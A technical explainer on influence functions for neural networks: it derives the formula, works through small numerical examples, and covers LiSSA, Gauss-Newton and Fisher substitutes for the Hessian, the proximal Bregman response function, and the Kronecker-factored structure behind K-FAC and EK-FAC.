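# Kronecker-Factored Approximations to the Hessian for Influence Functions in Neural Networks

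## What does an influence function measure, and why does it need an inverse Hessian?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation can affect an estimate. Machine-learning researchers now use it for training data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the examples that shaped it. The estimate requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has one row and one column for every model parameter. For a large neural network, this matrix is too big to store or invert. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) and its corrected form, EK-FAC, approximate it using a pair of small matrices for each layer of the network. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence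 Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to compute influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The name goes back to the statistician Frank Hampel, who treated influence as the derivative of an estimator with respect to its data in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). Koh and Liang applied the idea to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

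### From a re-weighted example to a formula

Suppose a model has D parameters, collected in a vector θ, and N training examples z₁ to z_N. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

Now give one example z some extra weight ε. It may be a new example or a second copy of an old one. The best parameters then depend on ε:

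θ(ε) = the minimiser of J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0, θ(ε) is the trained model. Setting ε = 1/N adds z to the dataset with the same weight as every other example, and setting ε = −1/N removes an example that was already there. Finding θ(1/N) by retraining would take a million training runs for a million examples, which Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* calls prohibitively expensive for large models. The influence function is instead the slope of θ(ε) at ε = 0, which can be computed without retraining.

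The slope follows from one fact about minima: the gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, is zero there. So for every ε,

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate both sides with respect to ε. The first term depends on ε only through θ(ε), so it contributes the Hessian of J times the slope θ′(ε). The second term depends on ε twice, once through the factor in front and once through θ(ε), and the product rule gives two pieces. Write H for the Hessian of J and H_z for the Hessian of the loss on z alone:

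H θ′(ε) + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) + ε H_z θ′(ε) = 0.

At ε = 0 the last piece vanishes. What remains is H θ′(0) = −∇L(z), and multiplying by the inverse of H gives

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

That is the influence of z on the parameters. A list of D small changes is hard to interpret, so people usually ask about some output f(θ) instead: the loss on a test image, say, or the log-probability of a sentence that a language model wrote. The example or output under study is the query. By the chain rule, the slope of f is the gradient of f multiplied into the slope of θ:

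**influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).**

Multiplying the influence by 1/N estimates the effect of adding z, and multiplying by −1/N estimates the effect of removing z. Comparing signs across papers requires care, because their meaning depends on f and on how the score is defined. If f is a loss, a negative influence means that z helps; if f is a log-probability, a positive influence means that z makes the output more likely. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) defines its score by deletion, which drops the minus sign.

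The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that training reached a minimum, and that H is invertible there. Ordinary neural networks don't reliably satisfy any of these conditions, so practical methods replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix and estimate a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function.

### A one-parameter case

The smallest useful example is estimating the average of the data 1, 2 and 3 with the loss L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)². The minimiser is the mean, θ = 2. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every data point, so H = 1.

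We now add the observation 6. The gradient of its loss at θ = 2 is 2 − 6 = −4, so the influence is −1 × (−4) = 4. With ε = 1/N = 1/3, the formula predicts a shift of 4/3. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, so the actual shift is 1.

The gap comes from εH_z, the term that vanished at ε = 0, where H_z is the curvature of the new example's loss. In their appendix, Koh and Liang first keep this term, which gives a parameter change of −(H + εH_z)⁻¹ ε∇L(z), and then drop it because it only matters at second order in ε. Here H_z = 1, so the fuller expression is 4ε/(1 + ε), which gives the correct change of 1 at ε = 1/3. The gradient from the example at 6 shrinks as the mean moves towards 6, and a linear approximation at ε = 0 doesn't account for this.

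For an average of N points, the formula overstates the effect of adding a point by a factor of (N + 1)/N, which is 4/3 here and almost exactly 1 for N = 55,000. It understates the effect of removing one. Deleting the 3 from the original data moves the mean by −1/2, but the formula predicts −1/3. The error can stay large for some examples even in a large dataset. If only one training example in a linear regression has a certain feature, the formula overstates how much adding a second would change that feature's coefficient by a factor of two, because the effective N is 1 however many other examples there are.

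Part of the discrepancy comes from how the weights are defined. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, defined the influence curve by giving the new observation a share ε of the weight and the old data the remaining 1 − ε. The slope at zero is again 4. But four equally weighted points correspond to ε = 1/4, so the estimated change is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and Hampel's version is exact for the mean. Neither version is exact for a neural network, and the two differ very little at realistic values of N.

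Predicting the change in a query's loss adds a second approximation, which treats that loss as linear in θ. Let f(θ) = ½(θ − 5)² be the loss on a query value of 5. Its gradient at θ = 2 is −3, so the influence of the 6 on f is −(−3)(1)(−4) = −12, and the predicted change is −12/3 = −4. The actual loss falls from 4.5 to 2, a change of −2.5. The prediction has the right sign but is much too large, partly because f is curved. An error of this size is unsurprising with only three data points. On a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn, retrained, and found that predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely.

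### What the inverse contributes

With one parameter, H⁻¹ is only a rescaling. With several, it changes the direction of the answer. Take

```
H = | 2  1 |        H⁻¹ = |  2/3  -1/3 |
    | 1  2 |              | -1/3   2/3 |
```

and an example whose loss gradient is (1, 0), so that to first order its loss depends on the first parameter alone. The predicted parameter change per unit of weight is −H⁻¹(1, 0) = (−2/3, 1/3). The second parameter moves too, although the example has no direct bearing on it. Lowering the first parameter on its own would hurt the fit to the rest of the data, and raising the second makes up for some of the damage. The off-diagonal entries of H carry that information.

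The eigenvectors of H give the same result. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Here, the direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 3 and the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1. The gradient is the sum ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1), and applying H⁻¹ divides each part by its eigenvalue, which gives (2/3, −1/3) as before. A large eigenvalue means that the training loss rises steeply in that direction, so the other training examples limit how far the parameters move, and influence is small. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small gradient can move the parameters a long way.

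Comparing gradients without H⁻¹ can give misleading results. Koh and Liang tried this on a logistic regression that separates 1s from 7s. Every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, an artefact of pixel values never being negative. With H⁻¹ included, many training images with the test image's label turned out to be harmful.

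### The size of the problem

For a model with D parameters, H has D² entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of D³ operations. The digit classifier trained on 55,000 images had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries and inverting it takes roughly 5 × 10¹¹ operations, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. A model with a billion parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take four million terabytes, and inverting the matrix would take about 10²⁷ operations.

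But the influence formula never uses H⁻¹ by itself. It uses H⁻¹ multiplied by a vector, an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), which has only D entries. The formula also leaves open which vector to multiply first. One could compute H⁻¹∇L(z) for each training example and then take its dot product with ∇f. Because H is symmetric, one can equally well solve for

u = H⁻¹ ∇f

once, and then score every training example with the dot product −u · ∇L(z). With ten queries and a million candidate examples, the first order takes a million IHVPs and the second takes ten. Each candidate still needs its own gradient, a real expense on a large training set, but a gradient is far cheaper than an IHVP. Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining, where every modified dataset needs a run of its own.

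### LiSSA, the older remedy

Koh and Liang computed the remaining handful of IHVPs with iterative solvers, which find H⁻¹v by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. These solvers can compute each product Hv without forming H. The dot product of the loss gradient and v is a single number, and differentiating it gives Hv with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

One classical solver, conjugate gradients, passes over the whole training set at every step. Koh and Liang found a stochastic method considerably faster: LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed for training convex models. It rests on the geometric series. For a number h between 0 and 1,

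1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

and the same identity holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. Written as a recursion, with a scaling factor α that brings the eigenvalues into range, it becomes

r₀ = v,  rⱼ = v + (I − αH̃ⱼ) rⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix and H̃ⱼ is the Hessian on a small random sample of the training data, drawn afresh at each step. After enough steps, αrⱼ approximates H⁻¹v. To see why, suppose the recursion has settled, so that r = v + r − αHr. Then αHr = v, and αr = H⁻¹v.

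On the 2×2 matrix above, with v = (1, 0), α = 1/3 and the exact H at each step, the successive estimates αrⱼ are (0.33, 0), (0.44, −0.11), (0.52, −0.19) and (0.57, −0.23), and they converge to (0.67, −0.33). The remaining error shrinks by a third each time. In general, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 − αμ, and the largest eigenvalue limits how big α can be. If the largest eigenvalue is a thousand times the smallest, 99.9% of the error along the slowest direction remains after each step, and cutting that error to a hundredth takes about 4,600 steps. The Hessians of neural networks tend to have eigenvalues spread at least that widely.

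Random sampling adds noise, so users average several runs. For their digit classifier, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps, with one randomly chosen image per step, and got accurate results from 50,000 Hessian-vector products. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. The method is quick on a model with 7,840 parameters, but on a large language model each of the thousands of steps takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the steps must run one after another because each uses the previous step's result.

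LiSSA also outputs a single vector, u, which works for only one query, so each new query means starting again from the beginning. Hong and colleagues contrast such iterative solvers, which approach the exact answer if they run long enough, with structured approximations, which replace the Hessian with a matrix of a simpler form. Structured approximations give up exactness from the start, but one can compute the inverse once, store it, and apply it to every later query. K-FAC and EK-FAC are approximations of this kind, and the structure they exploit comes from the way a neural network's layers use their weights.

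### Layers, vec and the Kronecker product

A layer of a simple neural network takes in a vector a of M numbers, its input activations. It multiplies them by a matrix of weights W, with P rows and M columns, to produce P pre-activations:

s = Wa.

The network then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of s (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and the results are the input activations of the next layer. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation. We can include the biases without new notation by appending a 1 to the vector a and a column of biases to W.

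Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in such a network, applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. At each layer it produces a vector g, whose P entries are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pre-activations in s.

The outer product combines two vectors, such as a and g, into a matrix. The entry of uvᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8).

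The Hessian is defined over one long vector of parameters, but a layer stores its weights as a matrix. The operation vec turns a matrix into a vector by stacking its columns, so the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes (1, 3, 2, 4). Software libraries usually stack rows instead, which gives (1, 2, 3, 4). Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that this mismatch causes bugs, because stacking rows reverses the order of the two factors in the Kronecker products that follow.

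The Kronecker product, written ⊗, builds a large matrix from two small ones. It multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second:

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     |  5   6  10  12 |
| 3  4 |  ⊗  | 7  8 |  =  |  7   8  14  16 |
                          | 15  18  20  24 |
                          | 21  24  28  32 |
```

The top left block is 1 times the second matrix, the top right block is 2 times it, and so on, so eight numbers determine all sixteen entries. The reduction is much greater for large matrices. An M×M matrix and a P×P matrix together have M² + P² entries, which determine a matrix with MP rows and MP columns, the size of the Hessian block for a layer with P × M weights.

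## Which matrix stands in for the Hessian?

K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix, not the Hessian itself. The two matrices are equal if the network's outputs are linear in its parameters. This substitution comes before any Kronecker product, and it changes what an influence score measures.

### What goes wrong with the Hessian

The formula −H⁻¹∇L(z) assumes that training reached the only minimum of the training loss. Grosse and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails for neural networks, for two reasons. A network with more parameters than the data can determine has many equally good minima. People also stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient at the final parameters isn't zero.

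Both problems can occur in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network's output is o = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has one training example, with input x = 1 and target y, and the loss is ½(o − y)². Both weights are 1, so the output is 1.

If the target is 1, the fit is perfect, as it is for every other pair of positive weights whose product is 1. The Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it has no inverse. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, −1), because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order.

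If the target is 0, training is unfinished, and the Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and −1. The Hessian has an inverse, but along the direction with the negative eigenvalue, −H⁻¹∇L points the same way as the gradient, so the formula wrongly predicts that giving an example more weight would raise the loss on that example. Iterative solvers fail too. LiSSA multiplies its error by 1 − αμ at each step, which is greater than 1 when the eigenvalue μ is negative, so the error grows.

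Large networks have the same defects. According to *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026), trained models persistently show a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports negative Hessian eigenvalues, and its spectra barely changed between the halfway point and the end of training. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. That result is only indicative, because it was measured on short passages from Wikipedia rather than the model's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published.

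These defects can change which examples are ranked as influential. In its curvature tests, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) ran a conjugate-gradient solver on the raw Hessian of a vision-language model for 10 steps and then for 160. The two lists of the ten most influential training examples had no examples in common.

Koh and Liang's remedy was damping, which adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue. With the Hessian, λ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, λ must be greater than 1, which substantially distorts the other eigenvalue, 3.

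### The Gauss-Newton part and the residual

Applying the chain rule twice separates the Hessian into two parts. For one training example, let o be the vector of network outputs. Write J, without an argument, for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter, and H_out for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to the outputs. Differentiating this product and averaging over the training examples gives

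H = E[Jᵀ H_out J] + E[Σₖ (∂L/∂oₖ) ∇²oₖ] = G + R.

The first part, G, is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual R contains the curvature of each output with respect to the parameters, weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If the outputs were linear in the parameters, every ∇²oₖ would be zero and H would equal G.

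G never has a negative eigenvalue when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy both are. For any direction v in parameter space,

vᵀGv = E[(Jv)ᵀ H_out (Jv)],

where Jv is the change in the outputs that a small step along v produces. A convex loss never curves downwards, so this can't be negative. It can be zero, however, so G needs damping too, but any positive λ is enough to make G + λI invertible.

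In the two-weight network, J is (1, 1) and H_out is 1, so both rows of G are (1, 1) whatever the target. The residual is (o − y) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the target is 0, the negative eigenvalue of H comes entirely from the residual. When the target is 2, the residual has the opposite sign and H is the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues of H are then 1, while those of G are still 2 and 0. G therefore misses some positive curvature as well as negative curvature. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) notes this as a general property.

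Martens also gives reasons to trust G more than H. In G, positive curvature from one example can't cancel negative curvature from another, so a sample of the data gives a steadier estimate of G than of H. The terms in R also tend to change sign as the parameters move, which makes them less reliable over longer distances. Both arguments come from optimisation, where the aim is a good next training step. Hong and colleagues warn that R may contain curvature that influence functions need, and in their experiments closer approximations to the Hessian gave better influence scores.

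### When the residual is small

The weights in R are the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, so R shrinks as the network approaches a perfect fit on every example. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the difference between H and G by a quantity proportional to the total size of these slopes. Fitting every example perfectly is a stronger condition than reaching a minimum, where the parameter gradients only have to cancel on average. Language models don't meet this condition because much of language is hard to predict. If a model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 0.3, which is common, the slope at that token's output is −0.7.

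R is also small when the network stays almost linear in its parameters throughout training. Very wide networks behave this way under suitable initialisation and a small learning rate (the neural tangent kernel regime).

In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, H and G have the same block for each layer. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, compute the loss's second derivatives at each layer's pre-activations recursively, working backwards from the output. Each activation function contributes a term containing its own second derivative, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Without those terms, the recursion for H is identical to the recursion for G.

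H and G can still differ between layers. Hong and colleagues show this with the two-weight network, where each weight is its own layer. For all three targets, the diagonal entries of H are 1, as in G, but the off-diagonal entries are 2, 1 and 0 respectively. This is a counterexample to Martens's statement that H and G coincide completely for ReLU networks.

K-FAC keeps only the blocks within layers. In a plain ReLU network, H and G differ only outside these blocks, so replacing H with G doesn't change what K-FAC approximates. These blocks of H and G aren't exactly equal in transformers, because attention and normalisation aren't piecewise linear.

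The measured spectra of G and H only partly agree. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* fits power laws to the long tail of small eigenvalues, with exponents of about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. Inversion gives the smallest eigenvalues the most weight, so this difference could matter for influence scores unless λ is much larger than the eigenvalues in the tail.

### Writing G with gradients alone

K-FAC builds its factors from gradients, so it needs G written as an average outer product of gradients. To get this form, it is enough to write the small matrix H_out as the average of rrᵀ over some random vector r. Then JᵀH_outJ is the average of (Jᵀr)(Jᵀr)ᵀ, and backpropagation computes Jᵀr when r is used as the gradient at the outputs.

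For a classifier or a language model, the outputs are logits, one unrestricted score per class or token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ). The cross-entropy loss for label y is

L = −log p_y = −o_y + log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is a vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives H_out = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. H_out doesn't depend on the label, because the label enters the loss only through the linear term −o_y.

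Now draw the label at random from the model's own prediction p. The average of e_y is p, and the average of e_y e_yᵀ is diag(p), so

E[(p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀ] = ppᵀ − ppᵀ − ppᵀ + diag(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

This is H_out, so the random vector r is p − e_y. G is therefore the average outer product of pseudo-gradients, Grosse and colleagues' term for parameter gradients computed with labels drawn from the model. This average is the Fisher matrix.

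Squared error works the same way. In the corresponding probabilistic model, the target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The gradient at the outputs is then pure noise, and its average outer product is the identity matrix, which is also the second derivative of ½‖o − y‖² with respect to o.

Martens gives the general condition. The loss must be the negative log-probability of the label, and its second derivative with respect to the outputs must equal the average of that second derivative over labels drawn from the model. The two are equal whenever the second derivative doesn't depend on the label. Exponential families, a large class of distributions, have this property if the network outputs their natural parameters, because the only term in the loss that involves both the label and the outputs is then linear in the outputs. For a softmax classifier, the outputs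 must therefore be the logits, with the softmax counted as part of the loss.

When a network predicts both the mean and the log-variance of a Gaussian, the loss isn't convex in these outputs, so the usual definition of G doesn't apply. For example, at a predicted mean of 0, a predicted log-variance of 0 and an observed value of 2, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). Its determinant is −2, so one eigenvalue is negative. The Fisher matrix is still defined and has no negative eigenvalues, and Martens suggests using it instead.

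### Sampled labels and training labels

The empirical Fisher instead uses gradients computed with the training labels, which are already at hand. Despite its name, it isn't an estimate of the Fisher matrix.

Suppose a model predicts p = (0.9, 0.1) for inputs whose true label is always class 1. With the training label, the gradient at the logits is (−0.1, 0.1), and every entry of its outer product has size 0.01. The entries of the correct matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, have size 0.09. Sampling labels from p gives this value on average. The sampled label is class 1 with probability 0.9, which gives entries of size 0.01, and class 2 with probability 0.1, which gives a gradient of (0.9, −0.9) and entries of size 0.81. The average is 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09, and nine tenths of it comes from class 2, which never occurs as a label in the data.

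The error grows with the model's confidence. At p = (0.99, 0.01) with a true label of class 1, the entries computed from training labels are 99 times too small. When the model is confidently wrong, they are too large. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and a true label of class 2, they are 0.81 instead of 0.09. The empirical Fisher therefore weights each example by how badly the model fits it, although the curvature depends only on the prediction.

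If class 2 really were the label one time in ten, the errors would average out. Kunstner and colleagues explain that, in general, this requires a model that can represent the true distribution of labels and enough data for the model's capacity. They think both are unlikely for large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. As the fit approaches perfect, the empirical Fisher goes to zero, while the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good match. In their logistic-regression examples, the empirical Fisher matched well for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy but poorly for misspecified models with at least 85%.

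When the matrix used in an influence function is near zero, the damping term λ dominates its inverse. The empirical Fisher looked stable in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* largely because damping dominated in most directions, so the scores were close to rescaled dot products of gradients and kept little curvature information.

According to Kunstner and colleagues, drawing one label per input gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. A single draw is noisy, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists it among the sources of error in EK-FAC. The experiments in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) still use sampled labels, drawn from each model's predictions with a different random seed for every model in an ensemble.

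Papers differ in which matrix they use, though, and their labels are unreliable. *LoRIF* (2026) builds its "Gauss-Newton" matrix from gradients on the training examples, which makes it an empirical Fisher. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), an EK-FAC study of how language models learn grammar, states that it uses the empirical Fisher and reports that the choice made no material difference, since the analysis relies only on the ranking of training sentences. That is plausible for language models, because their predicted probabilities often track real word frequencies fairly well, and a constant scaling error wouldn't change a ranking if damping were negligible. The result is weaker evidence that the choice is harmless for a classifier that has memorised its training set.

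### The proximal Bregman response function

Replacing H with G and adding λ can look like two numerical patches to a formula that has lost its meaning. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, instead identify an objective for which the patched formula is the right one. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. Written for up-weighting, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

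θ(ε) = the minimiser of (1/N) Σ Dᵢ(oᵢ(θ), oᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Bae and colleagues down-weight the example, so their formulas have the opposite sign.

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss and its tangent at the old output:

D(o, oˢ) = L(o) − L(oˢ) − ∇L(oˢ)ᵀ(o − oˢ).

For squared error this is ½‖o − oˢ‖². For softmax with cross-entropy it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new predicted probabilities have moved from the old ones. The training labels cancel in both cases, and the effect is the same as training with the old network's predictions as targets.

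The second term rewards a lower loss on z, in proportion to ε. The third penalises moving the weights themselves, which matters in directions where the weights can change without affecting any training prediction.

At ε = 0, only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a minimum of this objective even if it is not a minimum of the training loss. The classical derivation starts from a minimum, so it can now start from θˢ.

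The rest follows the same steps. The gradient of one divergence term is Jᵀ(∇L(o) − ∇L(oˢ)). Differentiating it again gives JᵀH_outJ plus a residual, as before, but the residual's weights are now the entries of ∇L(o) − ∇L(oˢ), which are zero at θˢ. The second derivative of the first term is therefore exactly G. The weight penalty adds λI, and setting the derivative of the whole gradient with respect to ε to zero gives

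(G + λI) θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θˢ) = 0, so **θ′(0) = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).**

In this derivation, λ is part of the problem definition and sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving the weights. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ, the formula divides the gradient by μ + λ. Where μ is much larger than λ, preserving predictions is the main limit on movement, and where μ is much smaller, the weight penalty is. When λ is very large, the formula divides the whole gradient by roughly λ, so the influence score becomes a scaled dot product of gradients. With a moderate λ, the formula shrinks the gradient more along directions that would change many training predictions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) credits this with favouring influence specific to the concept under study.

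### How this differs from retraining

The damped formula gives the direction in which the trained network's parameters would move if z counted slightly more, while the weights and the predictions on the training data had to stay close to their current values. Retraining without z instead shows which network would have resulted if z had never been in the training data.

The two-weight network with target 0 shows how far the answers can diverge. Its output is 1, and further training would bring it down to 0. Suppose a second example is added with the same input, a target of 2 and weight ε = 0.1. Training to convergence on both examples lowers the output from 1 to 0.18, even though the new example favours a higher output, because most of the change comes from finishing the original training. Under the PBRF, with λ small enough to ignore, the output rises from 1 to about 1.09, and this change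 is due to the new example alone.

Bae and colleagues call this difference the non-convergence gap. They identify two other differences between the questions: retraining from a fresh start may end in a different minimum, and the damping term limits how far the weights move. The remaining discrepancies are true errors, which come from treating the response as linear in ε and from solving for the IHVP inexactly.

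To measure the differences between the questions, the researchers trained a range of networks, deleted 20 random training examples in turn, and continued or repeated training under each objective. These differences accounted for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. For a small transformer trained on English text, the non-convergence gap was the largest. The table shows how influence estimates correlated with the actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digit images.

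| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, the individual correlations are rough, and the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52 for LeNet. Some agreement is expected because the formula is the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0, but the experiment shows that the derivative still predicts well at ε = 1/N, the size of a real deletion. The predictions become less reliable as more examples are removed at once. Raising λ reduces the linearisation error but increases the distance from ordinary retraining.

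Whether the PBRF is an adequate substitute for retraining depends on the use. Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't require exact retraining results. But a researcher needs those results to tell whether a model would have acquired an ability without certain documents. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, because the PBRF stays so close to the trained weights.

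A second justification for influence functions is closer to retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) start from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every step of a training run to find how the final weights depend on one example. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this method when training runs long enough, even if the loss is not convex. Because random initialisation and data order make every run different, they treat the result as a prediction about the distribution of trained networks rather than about any single one.

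## How does a layer's gradient turn into a Kronecker product?

The Gauss-Newton matrix G is an average of outer products of pseudo-gradients. In an ordinary layer, each pseudo-gradient comes from two short vectors, the input activations a and the backpropagated gradient g. The layer's block of G is therefore exactly an average of Kronecker products, which K-FAC approximates by averaging the two factors separately.

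### One example's gradient

The i-th pre-activation of a layer is

sᵢ = Wᵢ₁a₁ + Wᵢ₂a₂ + … + Wᵢ_M a_M.

A small change δ in the weight Wᵢⱼ changes sᵢ by δaⱼ and leaves every other pre-activation alone. The loss depends on W only through the pre-activations, and its derivative with respect to sᵢ is gᵢ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢaⱼ.

Arranged in the same shape as W, these derivatives form the outer product gaᵀ. With a = (1, 2, 3) and g = (4, 5), for example,

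```
gaᵀ = |  4   8  12 |
      |  5  10  15 |
```

Every row of gaᵀ is a multiple of a, and every column is a multiple of g. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 pre-activations, the 2,000 entries of a and g therefore determine a million derivatives. If an input activation is zero, the derivatives for all the weights that multiply it are zero. If a 1 is appended to a for the bias, the last column of gaᵀ is g.

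The formula holds whichever label produced g, so it covers ordinary gradients and pseudo-gradients alike.

Backpropagation already computes both vectors, as the algorithm in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) shows, but standard software doesn't keep them. The deep-learning library PyTorch adds up the weight gradients of all the examples in a batch, and the individual vectors can't be recovered from that sum. The online explainer *Influence functions* therefore collects them with hooks, small functions that PyTorch runs whenever data passes through a layer. One hook saves *a* during the forward pass and another saves *g* during the backward pass.

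If a layer uses its weights several times on one example, as a transformer does across tokens, the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each use.

### Stacking the entries

G treats the parameters as one long vector, so the matrix gaᵀ has to become a vector as well. Its j-th column is aⱼ times g. Stacking the columns puts a₁g on top, then a₂g, and so on, which is the Kronecker product of a and g:

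**vec(gaᵀ) = a ⊗ g.**

Stacking the columns reverses the order, so g comes first in the outer product but second in the Kronecker product. In the example above, this gives a ⊗ g = (4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15). Stacking the rows instead gives g ⊗ a = (4, 8, 12, 5, 10, 15).

The two vectors have the same length and contain the same numbers, so code that confuses them can run without an error and return wrong influence scores. Anyone who copies a column-stacking formula into PyTorch, which stacks rows, has to swap the factors.

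The order of the factors also depends on the orientation of W. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) writes a layer's pre-activations as Wᵀ times its input, so its W is the transpose of the one used here. It puts the input factor first, which is correct for that W only if the rows are stacked. In all these cases, the factor on the right is the one whose index changes fastest along the stacked vector. Each step down a column of a P × M matrix W moves to a different pre-activation but keeps the same input, so stacking the columns puts the gradient factor on the right.

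Dangel and colleagues recommend testing a K-FAC implementation on a dataset with a single example. With only one input to average over, K-FAC's block for each layer should equal the exact block, which automatic differentiation can compute independently for a small network. Their tests check both stacking orders.

### The exact block

The next step uses the mixed-product rule for Kronecker products. For any matrices whose sizes allow the products KX and LY,

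(K ⊗ L)(X ⊗ Y) = KX ⊗ LY.

Transposing a Kronecker product transposes each factor and keeps their order. Treating a and g as matrices with one column, the outer product of one example's gradient with itself is

(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ = (a ⊗ g)(aᵀ ⊗ gᵀ) = aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ.

Entry by entry, the rule only changes the order in which four numbers are multiplied. For the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ,

(gᵢaⱼ)(gₖaₗ) = (aⱼaₗ)(gᵢgₖ).

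In the numerical example, the derivatives for W₁₂ and W₂₃ are 8 and 15, and their product is 120. The right-hand side is (2 × 3)(4 × 5), which is also 120.

Averaging over the training inputs and the sampled labels gives the layer's block of G:

**G_layer = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ].**

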